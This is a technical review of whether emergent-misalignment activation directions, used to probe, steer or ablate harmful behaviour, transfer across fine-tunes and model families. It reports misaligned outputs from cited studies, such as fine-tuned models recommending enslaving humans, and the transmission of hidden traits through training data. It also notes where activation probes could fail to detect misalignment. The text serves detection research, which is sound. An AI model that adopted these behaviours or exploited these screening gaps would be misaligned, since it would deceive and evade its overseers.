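# Transfer of misalignment directions across language model families, sizes and tokenizers

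## What a misalignment direction is and why it is tied to one model

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of harmful examples. Researchers often find that the change inside such a model corresponds to a direction, which is a list of numbers that can be compared with the model's internal state to help separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Finding a direction takes labelled examples and usually a misaligned model to study, and developers keep releasing new models. If a direction found in one model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, could also be used to screen fine-tuned versions of another, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, it would save much of this work.

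In the best-known demonstration of the behaviour, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer was code with an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers recommended enslaving humans or hiring a hitman. Three control models did not show similar behaviour: one trained on secure code, one trained to stop refusing harmful requests, and one trained on the same insecure code but with a user who explicitly asked for it. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, and other groups have since reproduced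 the effect in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

### Activations, layers and adapters

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Model families usually have their own tokenizers to split text into tokens, so the same sentence can yield different tokens in a Qwen and in a Llama. The model looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The running sum is the residual stream, and the vector it holds for one token at one layer is an activation. The length of that vector, the model's width, is the same at every layer but differs between models, as does the number of layers. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) studies four small models.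 Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, Gemma-2-2B and Ministral-3-3B have 26 each, and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28.

Much fine-tuning leaves the released weights unchanged. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to $W$ to give $W + BA$. Syed fine-tuned all four models this way. Switching the adapter off restores the starting model, which makes before-and-after comparisons easy.

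### Two directions under one name

The contrast direction compares responses within one model. A researcher takes $N$ prompts, each with a misaligned and an aligned response, runs both through the model, and averages the activations at layer $l$ over the tokens of each response. The direction is the mean difference:

$$v_l^{\text{contrast}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_{i,l}^{\text{misaligned}} - \bar h_{i,l}^{\text{aligned}}\right)$$

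*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 such pairs and then scales the result to length 1. Averaging within each response first gives long and short responses equal weight.

The shift direction compares two models on the same prompts, the fine-tuned one and its base:

$$v_l^{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{i,l}^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{i,l}^{\text{base}}\right)$$

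Syed computed this one over 115 prompts, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written a word of its answer.

Papers use the term "difference in means" for two different contrasts, which causes confusion. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the direction that Soligo and colleagues published in 2025 as a contrast between a misaligned model and the same model before fine-tuning. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which follows the same 2025 method, correctly describes it as a contrast between misaligned and aligned responses within the fine-tuned model.

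The contrast and shift directions can differ. The contrast direction comes from running different text through the same weights, so it also picks up other differences between the two sets of responses, such as topic, bluntness and sentence length. For this reason, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* treats its vector as a tool for tracing, not as a measure of misalignment. The shift direction comes from changing the weights while keeping the text fixed, so it includes everything that fine-tuning altered, such as a new habit of inserting code into conversation. Even a model fine-tuned on cookery recipes has a shift direction. A contrast direction exists without any fine-tuning, since the model can be given responses written elsewhere.

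### Reading, steering and ablation

A direction has three uses, which a toy model of width 3 can illustrate. Let the direction, scaled to length 1, be $\hat v = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, and the activation during a harmful answer be $h = (2,\ 1,\ 5)$.

Reading an activation means taking its dot product with the direction, which here is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 5 = 2.0$. A direction used this way is called a probe, and the dot product is the activation's score. If a harmless answer gives the activation $(2,\ -1,\ 5)$, its score is $0.4$, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the two activations.

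Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction at the activation while the model runs. Subtracting $\hat v$ once gives $(1.4,\ 0.2,\ 5)$, with a score of 1.0. Adding it three times gives $(3.8,\ 3.4,\ 5)$, with a score of 5.0. The later layers then compute from the altered activation, and the experimenter checks whether the answers change.

Ablation removes exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains:

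$$h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v = (2,\ 1,\ 5) - 2.0 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) = (0.8,\ -0.6,\ 5)$$

The score of the result is zero, and the third number, which has no part in the direction, stays as it was.

A direction that can be used to detect a behaviour may not steer it. Detection requires only that the probe's score correlate with the behaviour, but steering works only if the model's later layers use the activations' component along that direction.

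### Why the numbers mean nothing in another model

The first obstacle to comparing directions across models is that they can have different numbers of entries. The models in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) have widths between 2,560 and 4,096, and the dot product of a 2,560-entry vector with a 4,096-entry vector is undefined. Padding the shorter vector with zeros would not make the comparison meaningful, because entries at the same position in two models don't correspond to each other.

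A direction from one model can fail in another even when both have the same width, as the toy model shows. Suppose we rotate its first two axes by a quarter turn, so that every activation $(x,\ y,\ z)$ becomes $(-y,\ x,\ z)$, and rotate the next layer's weights in the same way. A unit with weights $(1,\ 0,\ 1)$ originally computed $2 + 5 = 7$ from the harmful activation $(2,\ 1,\ 5)$. With its rotated weights $(0,\ 1,\ 1)$, it still computes 7 from the rotated activation $(-1,\ 2,\ 5)$. The same holds for every other unit in that layer, so everything downstream is unchanged. But the old probe $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ now scores the harmful answer at 1.0 and the harmless one, whose activation has become $(1,\ 2,\ 5)$, at 2.2. With the threshold at 1.5, it flags the harmless answer and misses the harmful one.

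Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a method for shrinking models, prove that the same holds for a whole transformer, the design behind practically all current language models. Let $Q$ be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that $QQ^\top$ is the identity. Replace the weights as follows, with activations written as rows:

$$W_{\text{embed}} \to W_{\text{embed}}Q,\qquad W_{\text{in}} \to Q^\top W_{\text{in}},\qquad W_{\text{out}} \to W_{\text{out}}Q,\qquad W_{\text{head}} \to Q^\top W_{\text{head}}$$

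The embedding table now outputs $xQ$ instead of $x$. The input weights of the next block (an attention or feed-forward unit within a layer) undo the rotation, because $xQQ^\top W_{\text{in}} = xW_{\text{in}}$, so the block computes the same result as before. Its output weights rotate that result before adding it to the stream, so the running sum stays rotated until the output head undoes the rotation. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the same rotation must be used in the embeddings, all layers and the head, because they share a single stream.

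The argument still holds with the normalisation step between blocks. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides an activation by its length, which rotation does not change. Its learned scale factors would interfere, so one first folds them into the neighbouring weights. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction with all entries equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. SliceGPT avoids this problem by rewriting a LayerNorm model as an equivalent RMSNorm one.

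*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of rotation to the weights of Llama-2 models to make them easier to quantize, that is, to store in fewer bits. The rotation alone leaves the output unchanged but makes the activations look quite different. The original stream has a few entries far larger than the rest, and the rotation removes these outliers.

The theorem establishes that a model's behaviour does not determine its axes. Training could still favour some axes over others, and the outliers in Llama-2 suggest that it does to some degree. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested how far training runs differ in practice by comparing nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model of width 512, that differ only in their training seed. The rotation that best mapped one copy's activations onto another's was statistically indistinguishable from a random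 one. A rotation fitted to noise would look random too, so the stronger evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into candidate features and rebuilds them. An autoencoder trained on one copy rebuilt another copy's activations less accurately than predicting their average would. After one fitted rotation, it worked nearly as well as on the copy it was trained on. The paper is a single-author preprint on a model of 70 million parameters, and McCann leaves the test on models above 10 billion parameters to others.

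The coordinates of the residual stream need not match across models, although one theorem seems to suggest that they should. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that if two networks solve a hard enough task and their adjacent layers match up to a linear map, then the individual units that the task requires match as well. The proof requires a nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero, that acts on each coordinate separately. This holds for the neurons inside a block, but the residual stream reaches those neurons only through a weight matrix, and a change to that matrix can cancel any rotation of the stream.

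At realistic widths, the borrowed probe would mostly measure something irrelevant and would rarely reverse the ranking as neatly as in the toy example. In the models studied in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, the cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of only 0.016 to 0.020, so random directions are nearly perpendicular. If the axes of two models differ by a random rotation, a vector copied from one to the other works no better than a random vector, which experimenters use as a control.

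A direction is also specific to one layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 models and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the layers where it forms. In 15.4% of the 493 cases, the two directions had a cosine below 0.1, although two independent estimates at the same layer had a cosine of 0.97. So even if the axes of Qwen and Llama matched perfectly, it would still be unclear which of Llama's 16 layers should receive a vector from layer 20 of a 28-layer Qwen.

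### Derivatives keep their base model's axes

These problems do not arise within one base model, meaning one released model, whether or not its developer has already trained it to follow instructions. A model fine-tuned from that base, called a derivative, starts with the same embedding table and weights. Fine-tuning changes them slightly or, with LoRA, leaves them frozen and adds a small correction. Neither method rotates the whole residual stream, so researchers can at least test a vector from one derivative in another. The evidence on whether it then helps is mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites cosines above 0.8 between directions from different harmful datasets, but in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), ablating a direction from an insecure-code fine-tune raised misalignment in a medical-advice fine-tune of the same base.

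Whether a trait passes from one model to another through training data can depend on whether the models share initial weights. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers, filtered out those with sinister associations such as 666, and fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 on the rest. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time. In similar tests with a milder trait, a preference for a particular animal, transfer was reliable between models with the same initial weights and mostly failed between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B. Transfer also worked in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share an initialization. These experiments transferred traits by training on generated text, so they are analogous to transferring misalignment directions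 but not direct evidence about it.

Quantized derivatives may not share the base model's axes, because methods such as QuaRot and the more recent *ConQuR* (2026) merge a rotation of the residual stream into the weights. A rotated derivative can behave almost exactly like its unrotated version but have entirely different activations, on which the base model's vector is useless. Its embedding table also no longer matches the base model's, so a careful user can notice the rotation and undo it.

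### Reusing the vector and reusing the recipe

Syed describes a practical setting in which a company receives a fine-tuned model from a third party and runs a standard set of prompts through it. The company takes the dot product of the activations with a stored direction and compares the resulting scores with thresholds set on known-clean and known-misaligned examples. This requires one pass through the model per prompt and no second model to judge the answers. The stored direction might come from a Qwen model (the source model), while the received model is derived from a Llama model (the target model).

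The company can try to reuse the vector itself, which requires deciding which Llama layer corresponds to the Qwen layer and fitting a map between the two models' axes. Or it can reuse the procedure, running the same prompts and averaging in the Llama to get a new vector for that model. Claims that misalignment directions "work across families" often fail to distinguish between the two. Syed's procedure finds a separating direction in each of four families, which shows that the procedure works in all four, but this alone is no evidence that any of the four vectors means anything in the other three models.

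If the company knows which base model the derivative came from, it can compute a shift direction within minutes, since it has both models. But every fine-tune produces some shift, and to tell a harmful shift from a harmless one, the company needs an example of misalignment in the Llama's own coordinates. To get one, it must fine-tune a misaligned Llama itself, or at least collect labelled responses and check that the resulting direction predicts behaviour. It could skip this work if a vector from the Qwen also worked in the Llama.

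## How far one direction carries among fine-tunes of the same base model

Fine-tunes of the same base model share its coordinate axes, so researchers can apply a direction from one fine-tune to another without fitting a map between them. A direction that fails on a second fine-tune of the same Qwen model is unlikely to work on a Llama model, which makes same-base transfer a natural benchmark for transfer across families. Published results disagree even on same-base transfer, and much of the disagreement corresponds to differences in the data used to train the misaligned models.

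### Three kinds of bad advice

The main evidence that a direction transfers between fine-tunes of the same base model comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and a width of 5,120, on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. A typical financial example recommends cryptocurrency to a parent who wants a savings account for a child's education. They computed each contrast direction from a misaligned model's own answers.

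Nadaf summarises their results in an appendix to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Directions from different fine-tunes had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers, whereas random directions have similarities near zero. Removing the layer-24 direction at every layer cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at layer 24 alone cut them to 4%. Removing the same direction also cut misalignment by 90% and 78% in two fine-tunes trained on different data with different settings.

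A short calculation shows what a cosine of 0.8 is worth. Let $v$ be the target's own direction and $u$ the borrowed one, both of length 1, with cosine $c = u\cdot v$. Suppose that fine-tuning has moved an activation by $s$ units along $v$. Ablating $u$ leaves

$$sv - (sv\cdot u)\,u = s(v - cu),$$

and the score of this remainder along $v$ is $s(1-c^2)$. The ablation therefore removes a share $c^2$ of the shift: 64% at a cosine of 0.8, 25% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.1. A probe loses less, since the shift's score along $u$ is $sc$, or 80% of the full signal at a cosine of 0.8. Behaviour need not change in proportion to the score, so a 78% or 90% fall in misaligned answers is compatible with removing about two-thirds of the shift.

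The directions may agree because most of the direction seems to arise when the base model's later layers process the adapter's output. Those layers are the same in every LoRA fine-tune of that base, which would make the directions similar even when the adapters differ. The evidence comes from some of the fine-tunes that used rank-1 LoRA adapters, whose output lies along a single vector. That vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the contrast direction, and removing the contrast direction from the adapter's output lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. This explanation gives no reason to expect the same agreement in a model from another family, which has different layers.

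Nadaf also compared the shift directions of three published fine-tunes of the same Qwen model, one for each kind of advice. An index of how much the three shifts have in common was 0.90, against 0.11 for random adapters of matching size. But random adapters have learned nothing, and three harmless advice fine-tunes might also shift the model in similar ways. In another of Nadaf's experiments, training on a harmful mixture from four domains raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers by 128 nats (natural-log units), and training on a harmless mixture of equal size raised it by 115. Yet a judge model rated 26.9% of the first model's answers as misaligned and only 1.0% of the second's. Much of what fine-tuning changes is unrelated to harm, so some of the similarity among the three advice shifts may also be unrelated to harm.

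In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the same attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, produce the direction in different fine-tunes. They fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice. They then copied one head's output at a time from a fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this turned the base model's activation at layer 23 towards the fine-tuned model's contrast direction. Of the 368 heads in earlier layers, three ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If each top five were drawn at random, even one shared head would appear only about once in a thousand trials.

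These heads also affect behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the base model's output for the same text and compared this with replacing random heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tune of Qwen2.5-3B | Misaligned answers, unaltered | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
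| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Transplanting the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tune into another recovered, on average, between 59% and 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned responses over aligned ones.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because all these tests use the same nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three contrast directions from the same response pairs, which the medical model had written. Running identical text through three lightly modified copies of one model should almost automatically give similar directions, and similar directions tend to pick out the same heads. The replacement results don't depend on this, because they come from counts of the models' freely written answers. But every donor model in the transplants was misaligned, so heads from a harmless fine-tune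 might have worked as well.

### Insecure code gives another direction

All of these fine-tunes were trained on advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues extended the comparison to the insecure code with which Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, and to a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The preferences are harmless, but training on them also causes emergent misalignment. The team also rewrote some of the datasets as code, keeping the same content. The table gives the cosine between contrast directions, averaged across layers, for fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

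| Base model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
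| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The first row shows the same agreement that Soligo and colleagues found, but in a different base model. The Qwen rows vary content and format separately. Dangerous medical advice and odd taste in music have little content in common, but both datasets consist of conversational questions and answers, and their directions agree closely. Rewriting the medical advice as code reduces the agreement substantially, even though the content is the same. By the $c^2$ rule, ablating a direction with a cosine of 0.46 would remove only about a fifth of the shift.

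Li and colleagues then tried to reduce misalignment in one fine-tune by removing another's direction. Their medical-advice Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The near-zero cosine explains why removing the insecure-code direction didn't help, since that would take away less than 1% of the medical shift, but it doesn't explain why misalignment more than tripled.

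The medical model's activations may have lain on the aligned side of the insecure-code direction. Ablation removes a component whatever its sign, so it would have removed one that was restraining the model. Alternatively, removing any direction of similar weight at that layer might disturb the model this much. Li and colleagues report no random-direction control, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It still shows that ablating a direction from one misaligned derivative can make another derivative of the same base worse.

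### Why format might matter

To test format separately, Li and colleagues kept each dataset's content but changed how the examples were posed. In the original aesthetic data, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and the assistant names the recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the assistant writes one that returns the same sentence. They also converted the insecure code data into requests for programming advice. On Betley and colleagues' questions, the code format produced less misalignment than the advice format in every model and dataset tested, with an average drop of 52.5%.

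Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model's answers most on prompts that the base model already represents as similar to the training prompts. They ran the base model on the training prompts, averaged the activations, and measured the cosine distance of 822 other prompts from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

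The −0.73 correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which smooths out noise, before computing the correlation, and they reported the best layer for each model. Still, the correlation was negative in all 12 combinations and across many layers.

In Qwen2.5-32B's activation space, the three advice datasets are close together and the insecure code dataset is far from them. If a model learns misalignment mainly as a response to prompts in one region of that space, fine-tunes on nearby datasets should acquire similar misalignment directions, but the directions could differ between fine-tunes on distant datasets.

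Other work supports parts of this account. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports that activations from before fine-tuning can predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions will be afterwards. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models fine-tuned on one combination of task and topic stayed substantially misaligned when only the topic changed, but were much less misaligned when the task changed, even if the topics were similar. That result is about behaviour rather than directions, but it fits the table, where changing the subject matters less than changing what the user asks the model to do.

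OpenAI researchers have offered a different explanation for why insecure code causes less misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused similar amounts of misalignment, and more than insecure code did. The researchers attributed the gap to how they had generated the advice data, not to anything about code itself. The reformatting test is better evidence that format matters, because it holds the content fixed. However, rewriting the examples also generates new data, and it could change more than the format.

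The lower cosines could also reflect weaker misalignment. A model that gives half as many misaligned answers provides fewer examples for computing a contrast direction, and the resulting noise pulls the cosine towards zero. This might account for some of the drop from 0.80 to 0.46. It explains the last row of the table less well, because the cosine there was below zero at every layer.

### Six Llama fine-tunes from three groups

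Evidence from Llama also suggests that the direction depends on training data, although it fits the format explanation less well. An unpublished draft compares steering vectors from six fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained by three research groups. Two groups independently trained a model on bad medical advice, and their vectors had a cosine of 0.85, so the direction stayed similar despite different researchers and training set-ups. The vectors for financial and extreme-sports advice had a cosine of 0.75, while those for helpful but profane answers and malicious answers had a cosine of 0.41.

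The cosines between the three pairs were near zero or negative, such as −0.24 between medical advice and profanity. The low similarity between medical advice and the financial and sports pair is harder to explain, because all three datasets use an advice format and their directions agreed in Qwen. One reason may be that the draft takes each vector from the layer where it steered best, and these layers varied slightly between models. Comparing directions from different layers can make them look less alike than they are. The draft also describes a dominant shared component in one place and wholly independent mechanisms in another, so its geometric conclusions deserve less weight than the raw cosines.

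In its steering experiments, vectors from the profane and malicious models raised misalignment in the advice models with a reported effectiveness of 57 to 64%, although they were almost perpendicular to the advice models' own vectors. Vectors from the advice models were only 12 to 15% effective on the profane and malicious models. A vector can therefore steer a model strongly without resembling that model's own misalignment direction, so successful steering alone doesn't establish that two models share a direction.

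### How far the results conflict

The measurements on Qwen and Olmo are compatible. Soligo and colleagues, Nadaf, and Haseeb and Tahir all used the same three advice datasets, which Turner, Soligo and three co-authors had released in 2025. Li and colleagues also found agreement between two of those datasets, and found disagreement only when they added insecure code. The dispute is over interpretation. Cosines above 0.8 between directions from three closely related datasets don't establish a general direction for misalignment, and the insecure-code result is strong evidence against a single direction that works for every model derived from the same base.

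Training method may explain part of the difference. Soligo and colleagues used LoRA, as did the others who found agreement, while Li and colleagues updated all the weights of their medical and insecure-code Olmo models. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared the two methods using the same insecure code and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The shift direction had a cosine of +0.17 with the misalignment direction under rank-1 LoRA and −0.10 under full fine-tuning, so the fully fine-tuned model moved slightly away from misalignment. Low-rank LoRA also produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, against 0.3% for full fine-tuning. An insecure-code direction may therefore depend on the training method as well as the data. Differences between datasets still matter under full fine-tuning, though, since Li and colleagues found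 that distance from the training data predicted misalignment in fully fine-tuned models.

A direction taken from the base model itself might not depend on any one harmful dataset. Nadaf ran the same responses through the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected the described character. Nadaf kept four directions for each of four domains, including code. The four sets had an overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected for random sets.

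Adding the resulting directions to the unmodified model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random vector of the same size produced none. Removing them from a misaligned derivative as it generated answers eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%). Soligo and colleagues' directions from misaligned fine-tunes worked much better, although the two methods differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

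Li and colleagues give a reason to expect such a gap. They found that harmfulness fell with distance from the fine-tuning data in fine-tuned models (correlation −0.75), but hardly at all in models instructed to act evil (average correlation −0.08). Harmful behaviour therefore varies across prompts differently after fine-tuning than under a role-play instruction, so a direction based on role-play could miss part of what fine-tuning changes.

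Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from one Qwen2.5 checkpoint and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. With the direction added, 2.83% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. This suggests that some of the structure survives when developers train one pretrained model in different ways, but the effect is small.

### Consequences for screening

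A company that stores only a direction from a medical-advice fine-tune could miss an insecure-code fine-tune of the same base model. It would do better to store several directions for each base model, drawn from harmful data in different formats, and to test each one on derivatives whose training data it didn't use to find the directions. Most of the evidence so far concerns cosines, steering and ablation, which don't test whether a probe's scores separate harmful derivatives from harmless ones, as screening requires.

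Even a model's own misalignment direction can predict its behaviour poorly. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of evaluation questions, which barely changed the questions' meaning but greatly changed how harmful the answers were. Projections onto each model's own direction correlated with those changes at 0.69 in a Qwen3.5-27B fine-tune, 0.34 in a Qwen2.5-32B one and −0.06 in a Gemma-3-27B one. A direction taken from another fine-tune is unlikely to be more reliable.

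A company that screens fine-tunes using activations from only general questions may also miss some harmful ones. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on acceptable examples of sharing and keeping research data. The model then gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of questions about users' privacy, up from 2.4%, but to only 0.8% of the general questions usually used to test for emergent misalignment.

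Differences in training data also complicate tests across families. If a direction from a Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice fails on a Llama model fine-tuned on insecure code, the cause could be the change of family, the change of data or both. A fair test fine-tunes the source and target on the same harmful data, as Syed did with insecure code in four small models. It should also include another fine-tune of the source's base model, trained on different data, to measure how much performance the direction loses when only the data changes.

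## What independently trained language models have in common

Two fine-tunes of the same Qwen model start from identical activations. A Qwen and a Llama start from different random weights and train on different text, so any likeness between their activations has to come from what training does to both. Discussions of this likeness often run three claims together:

- Models place similar texts near each other, so two soup recipes are close together in both Qwen and Llama.
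- Models encode a given concept along matching directions, so once someone has matched their axes, the direction for "elephant" in Qwen points the same way as the one in Llama.
- Fine-tuning on the same harmful data moves models along matching directions.

Using a direction from a misaligned Qwen model to screen a Llama derivative for misalignment depends on something close to the claim about fine-tuning. Most of the published evidence instead concerns which texts models represent as similar.

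### Which texts are neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, tasks and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that good models recover the same objects from either. One argument for it is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have less room to differ.

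To compare two models, Huh and colleagues run the same items through both, list each item's $k$ nearest neighbours within each model, and average the share of neighbours that appear in both lists. They avoid comparing activations directly because two models can differ in width and axes.

Take five texts, with $k=2$: recipes for soup and bread, advice on fevers and burns, and a tip about shares. Suppose the soup recipe's nearest neighbours are bread and fever in Qwen but bread and burn in Llama, an overlap of one half. If one other text also has an overlap of one half and the remaining three match fully, the score is $m = (0.5+0.5+1+1+1)/5 = 0.8$. That sounds high, but each list holds two of only four possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would score $\kappa = k/(n-1) = 0.5$ on average. Rescaling the score so that chance gives 0 and full agreement gives 1 yields

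$$\frac{m-\kappa}{1-\kappa} = \frac{0.8-0.5}{1-0.5} = 0.6.$$

Huh and colleagues used this measure to compare 78 vision models and found that models that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models.

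### Correcting for width and depth

Some of this apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their activations are unrelated.

Model width and depth can both inflate similarity scores. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common alternative to neighbour lists, compares all the pairwise similarities between items at once. The CKA score expected by chance grows roughly with the width divided by the number of items. In the comparison of pictures and captions, which used 1,024 items, that ratio reached 8. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For a 28-layer Qwen and a 16-layer Llama, that is the best of 448 scores, which will be higher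 than a typical one even if all 448 are noise.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling which caption goes with which picture and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is a high percentile of the shuffled scores, typically the 95th, a score $s$ with a maximum of 1 becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbour-list overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, they agreed more with the vision models on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that only neighbourhoods converge.

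Researchers disagree about the correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating a maximum over layers can by itself remove the trend in CKA, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that neighbour lists and CKA differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models are converging towards.

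Much of this dispute is about whether vision and language models become more alike as they grow. Similarity is much easier to establish between two language models from different families, whose representations are highly similar even on a version of CKA that corrects for chance.

### One rotation for many words

The evidence for that comes from Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, who also tested whether concepts have matching directions. They give each word $t$ a vector at layer $l$, defined as

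$$v_t = J_l^\top u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the word's row in the output head, and $J_l$ measures how a small change at layer $l$ alters the final layer on average over many texts. The result is the direction at layer $l$ that most raises the model's tendency to produce the word, so it is a steering vector.

The first comparison covered 23 language models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families and used 1,456 words. In late layers, the average centered kernel alignment (CKA, a measure of similarity) between models from different families was 0.78, against 0.002 when the word labels were shuffled. Ordinary activations gave 0.76. The output heads alone gave 0.64, so part of this similarity exists before any layer has acted.

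Next they looked for a rotation that carries one model's word vectors onto another's. Given the centred vectors of many words in a source model $A$ and a target model $B$, they fitted the orthogonal matrix

$$R = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\ \sum_t \lVert Q v_t^A - v_t^B \rVert^2.$$

When the two models' widths differ, the rotation acts only on a subspace that fits in both. Murphy and Brostow fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stem with them, for 56 source–target pairs among 17 models. They added the rotated vector to the target's activations and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. For example, adding a vector for "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "invoice". The table gives the rank correlation between these side effects and those of the target's own vector for the same word.

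| Vector added to the target model | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Source vector, rotated | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Source vector, through the best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Source output-head row, through a linear map | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Source vector, rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0.00 or below | 0.00 or below |

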